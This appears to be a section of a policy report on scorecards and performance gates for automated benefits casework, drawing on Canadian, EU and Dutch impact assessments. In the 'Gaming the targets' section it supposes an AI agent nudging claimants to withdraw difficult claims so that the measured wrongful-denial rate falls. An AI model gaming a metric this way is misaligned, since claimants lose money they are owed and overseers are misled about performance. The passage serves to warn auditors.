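The researchers collected 3,227 posts from Canadian immigration forums to see how applicants experienced the process. About 5% of the posts concerned these visas. People compared waiting times, which had grown from around 210 days to more than 390, and tried to work out what a standard refusal letter meant. One poster wanted parents to visit before a baby was due. Forum users are not typical applicants, and the posts cannot show that the system caused any delay. But they show that waiting was a large part of the burden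 on people, which the rating barely reflects.

A Treasury Board official conceded in the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* that the quality of completed assessments varies, and departments do not have to work with the official's team when they fill one in. The World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 published assessments by August of that year. Canada's first federal register of AI systems, released in November 2025, lists 409 systems. The counts aren't directly comparable, since 86% of the registered systems are for internal use and many play no part in decisions about clients. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found that the register's entries regularly leave out the judgement and training that staff need to run the systems, and warned that such disclosure can become "performative compliance".

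Still, outsiders could criticise the visa assessment only because Canada published it. The directive also requires departments to publish information on how effective and efficient each system is. That comes closer to a scorecard, although departments choose what to report.

### The European and Dutch assessments

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. They have to describe:

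- what they will use the system for, how often and for how long
- which people it is likely to affect and how it could harm them
- how staff will oversee it
- what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

They then send the results to a supervisory authority. The assessment has no score or pass mark. The duty does not yet apply to benefits systems, so there is no record of how agencies fill in the assessment.

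The nearest evidence comes from the Netherlands, where Utrecht University designed a Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) for the interior ministry in 2021. A team of lawyers, technical staff and managers works through a list of questions and discusses whether the benefits of an algorithm justify its effect on people's rights. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes 15 trials in Dutch public bodies, including the tax administration and several municipalities.

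Participants who had doubted the value of the sessions were usually pleased afterwards, and some sessions exposed problems that the organisation then had to deal with. But the ministry struggled to find enough volunteers, even after it opened the trials to bodies other than municipalities. Some organisations could not tell whether their technology counted as an algorithm at all. The standard format took five hours, and groups often had time to discuss data quality or performance only in general terms. Groups ranged from three to twenty people, and one participant did not know why they had been told to attend.

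Organisations also didn't know when an answer was good enough, because the FRAIA form gives no guidance on this. Straatman and colleagues worry that it could become a "checkbox", and write that "The FRAIA does not test; it facilitates." An organisation has reason to change or drop an algorithm if the team concludes that it harms rights too much, but a favourable conclusion is not a reason to go ahead.

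Ordinary use would probably give worse results, because the organisations had volunteered, expert moderators led every session, and the people who evaluated the trials had also run them. One of them had helped to design the form. The Dutch government published a revised version in February 2026.

A department can improve its score on the Canadian form without making anyone safer. The Dutch form prompts good discussion but doesn't commit anyone to anything. Both also depend on what a project team expects before launch. An agency can use them to decide which gates a system needs, but only audits of real claims can show whether the system passes them.

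### Gaming the targets

Once a number has consequences, people will try to improve the number whether or not the service improves. In 2014 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs examined the department's hospital in Phoenix, Arizona. The department aimed at the time to see new patients within 14 days, and reported waiting times counted towards managers' awards and pay rises. For a sample of 226 veterans, the hospital had reported an average wait of 24 days for a first primary care appointment, but the true average was 115 days. The inspector general also found 1,700 veterans who were waiting for an appointment but were not on the official waiting list.

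The benefits office could cheat in much the same way. It might not count people who withdraw their claims as wrongly denied, because it never refused them. Suppose the agent tells people with difficult claims that they can withdraw and apply again later, and 304 of the 560 people it would have wrongly refused do so. The measured share of valid claimants still wrongly denied falls from 6.6% to 3.0%. The agent alone now passes the gate, and the office picks it because it is cheapest, although no claimant has received more money.

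Auditors should calculate rates from everyone who started a claim, and their sample should include claims that were withdrawn or closed for lack of a reply. It also helps to pair each target with a measure that would get worse if someone cheated to meet the target. For example, average waits can be paired with the age of open claims. Managers' bonuses should not depend on figures they produce themselves.

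Cheating is easier with an agent than with many clerks, because one sentence in its instructions about how easy it is to withdraw would reach thousands of people the same day. But the agent's instructions are in writing, while clerks can pass on a hint in conversation, so auditors should read every version of the instructions.

### Who sets the gates

In Canada the senior official in charge of a programme is responsible for its impact assessment, and the score determines whether anyone higher up has to approve the system. The person who wants the system therefore influences how closely others examine it. Expert review, which is compulsory from Level II upwards, is a partial check. Under a guide from the Government of Canada (2025), the reviewers examine the completed assessment and its supporting documents.

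An agency that has to cut its budget is badly placed to set its gates alone. In the worked example, the choice between a 3% gate and a 7% gate decides whether 287 more people go without money they are owed. The argument for letting the agency decide is that it knows what is achievable. A parliament might demand that no valid claim ever fail, and every design, including the present staff, would break that rule.

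The agency can publish the plot of its options. After hearing from claimants' organisations, a minister or parliament can choose the gate in public, before the results are known. An audit body outside the programme can then measure the results, and someone with the power to stop the system must do so if it fails the gate. Without this enforcement a gate has little effect, as with the US Department of Labor's quality standard for unemployment decisions, which is often missed.

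Agencies can't choose every minimum themselves. If the law entitles everyone to reasons, a gate requiring 95% of letters to be adequate doesn't make the other 5% lawful, and the people who received them can still challenge the decision. The gate only sets the point at which the agency has to stop or change the whole system.

### Can legitimacy be scored?

Abiri, who treats legitimacy as public recognition, gives grounds for rejecting such a scorecard altogether. People want to know what gives someone the right to decide, and they can't learn that from a table of error rates. Social media companies let far more people publish, yet still faced a crisis over who had given them the authority to set the rules. Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up an Oversight Board that hears appeals and publishes its reasons. Abiri thinks a body like that can justify how a company uses its power, but not why the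 company should have it.

The objection matters for casework because most agents run on models made by private companies. Those companies shape how the models behave before an agency writes any instructions, and no parliament votes on their choices. An agency could pass every gate and still have no good answer for a claimant who asks who approved the model's behavior.

Abiri proposes three principles. Recognised public institutions should make the rules, the rules and reasons should take a form that people know, and everyone should have a credible second look. The second look is easy to measure through redress rates and time to remedy. Agencies can test whether reasons are familiar by asking people why they were refused. Whether a recognised public institution made the rules cannot be rated on a scale, but the scorecard can include it as a yes-or-no question with a public answer. A scorecard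 with that question would have exposed the lack of public notice in Arkansas before anyone lost home care.

The measures can show that a system lacks legitimacy but cannot prove that it is legitimate. An office that wrongly denies 7% of valid claimants and can't explain its letters has a legitimacy problem whatever people feel about it. Even if an office meets every required threshold, the public may not want a machine to decide and is entitled to refuse. A single figure labelled "legitimacy" would be misleading, because readers would take it as a verdict on the system.

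Numbers can crowd out judgement, as others object. But agencies already measure speed and cost, so omitting the other measures would leave those two as the only ones, without restoring judgement.

### A model scorecard

The scorecard below would suit the invented benefits office. The gates are examples, and each agency would need to set its own. Cost has no gate because the office uses it only to choose between designs that pass every gate.

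| Measure | Data source | Frequency | Gate | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public authority for the agent and its rules | Published rules and approvals | Before launch and at each rule change | Yes | Minister |
| Time to final settlement | Case records, including open claims | Monthly | 90th percentile no longer than before the agent | Head of operations |
| Cost per case, with review and appeals | Agency and tribunal accounts | Quarterly | None | Finance director |
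| Valid claimants still wrongly denied | Blind audit of refused and withdrawn claims, appeal records | Quarterly, pooled over a year | At most 3% | Outside auditor |
| Wrongful grants | Blind audit of granted claims | Quarterly, pooled over a year | At most 6% of invalid claims | Outside auditor |
| Premature decisions | Audit of files as they stood on the day | Quarterly | At most 5% of refusals | Outside auditor |
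| Gap in wrongful denials between groups | Same audit, with extra cases from small groups | Yearly | At most 2 points | Outside auditor |
| Letters that give the rule and the decisive fact | 400 letters checked against their files | Quarterly | At least 95% | Head of decisions |
| People who could answer the evidence against them | Message logs | Monthly | At least 95% | Head of decisions |
| Money collected during open disputes | Payment records | Monthly | Zero | Finance director |
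| Response to each lost appeal | Register of rulings | Monthly | Apply to all, appeal or explain within 28 days | Chief lawyer |
| Mistakes that reviewers catch | Planted files | Quarterly | At least 50% | Head of decisions |
| Decisions a new official can reconstruct | Sample of old decisions | Yearly | At least 95% | Records officer |
| Acceptance among rightly and wrongly refused people | Survey of audited claimants | Yearly | None | Outside auditor |
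| Trained staff who can take over | Staffing records and a practice pause | Yearly | Enough for each week's new claims | Head of operations |

Filling in the scorecard costs money. If an auditor needs two hours per refusal and an hour costs €60, checking 1,000 refusals a year adds €12 to the cost of each of the 10,000 claims. The mixed design then costs €44 per claim instead of €32, still less than the €60 for staff alone. A larger agency pays far less per claim, because the sample hardly has to grow with the caseload. A small town that decides 500 claims a year could not afford this audit alone. It would do better to share auditors and an agent with its neighbours, so that one sample covers them all.

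An office that issues building permits would need different gates. A wrongly granted permit can harm neighbours, and a finished building is hard to remove. The gate on wrongful grants should therefore be at least as strict as the one on denials, and the appeal figures should include appeals by neighbours.
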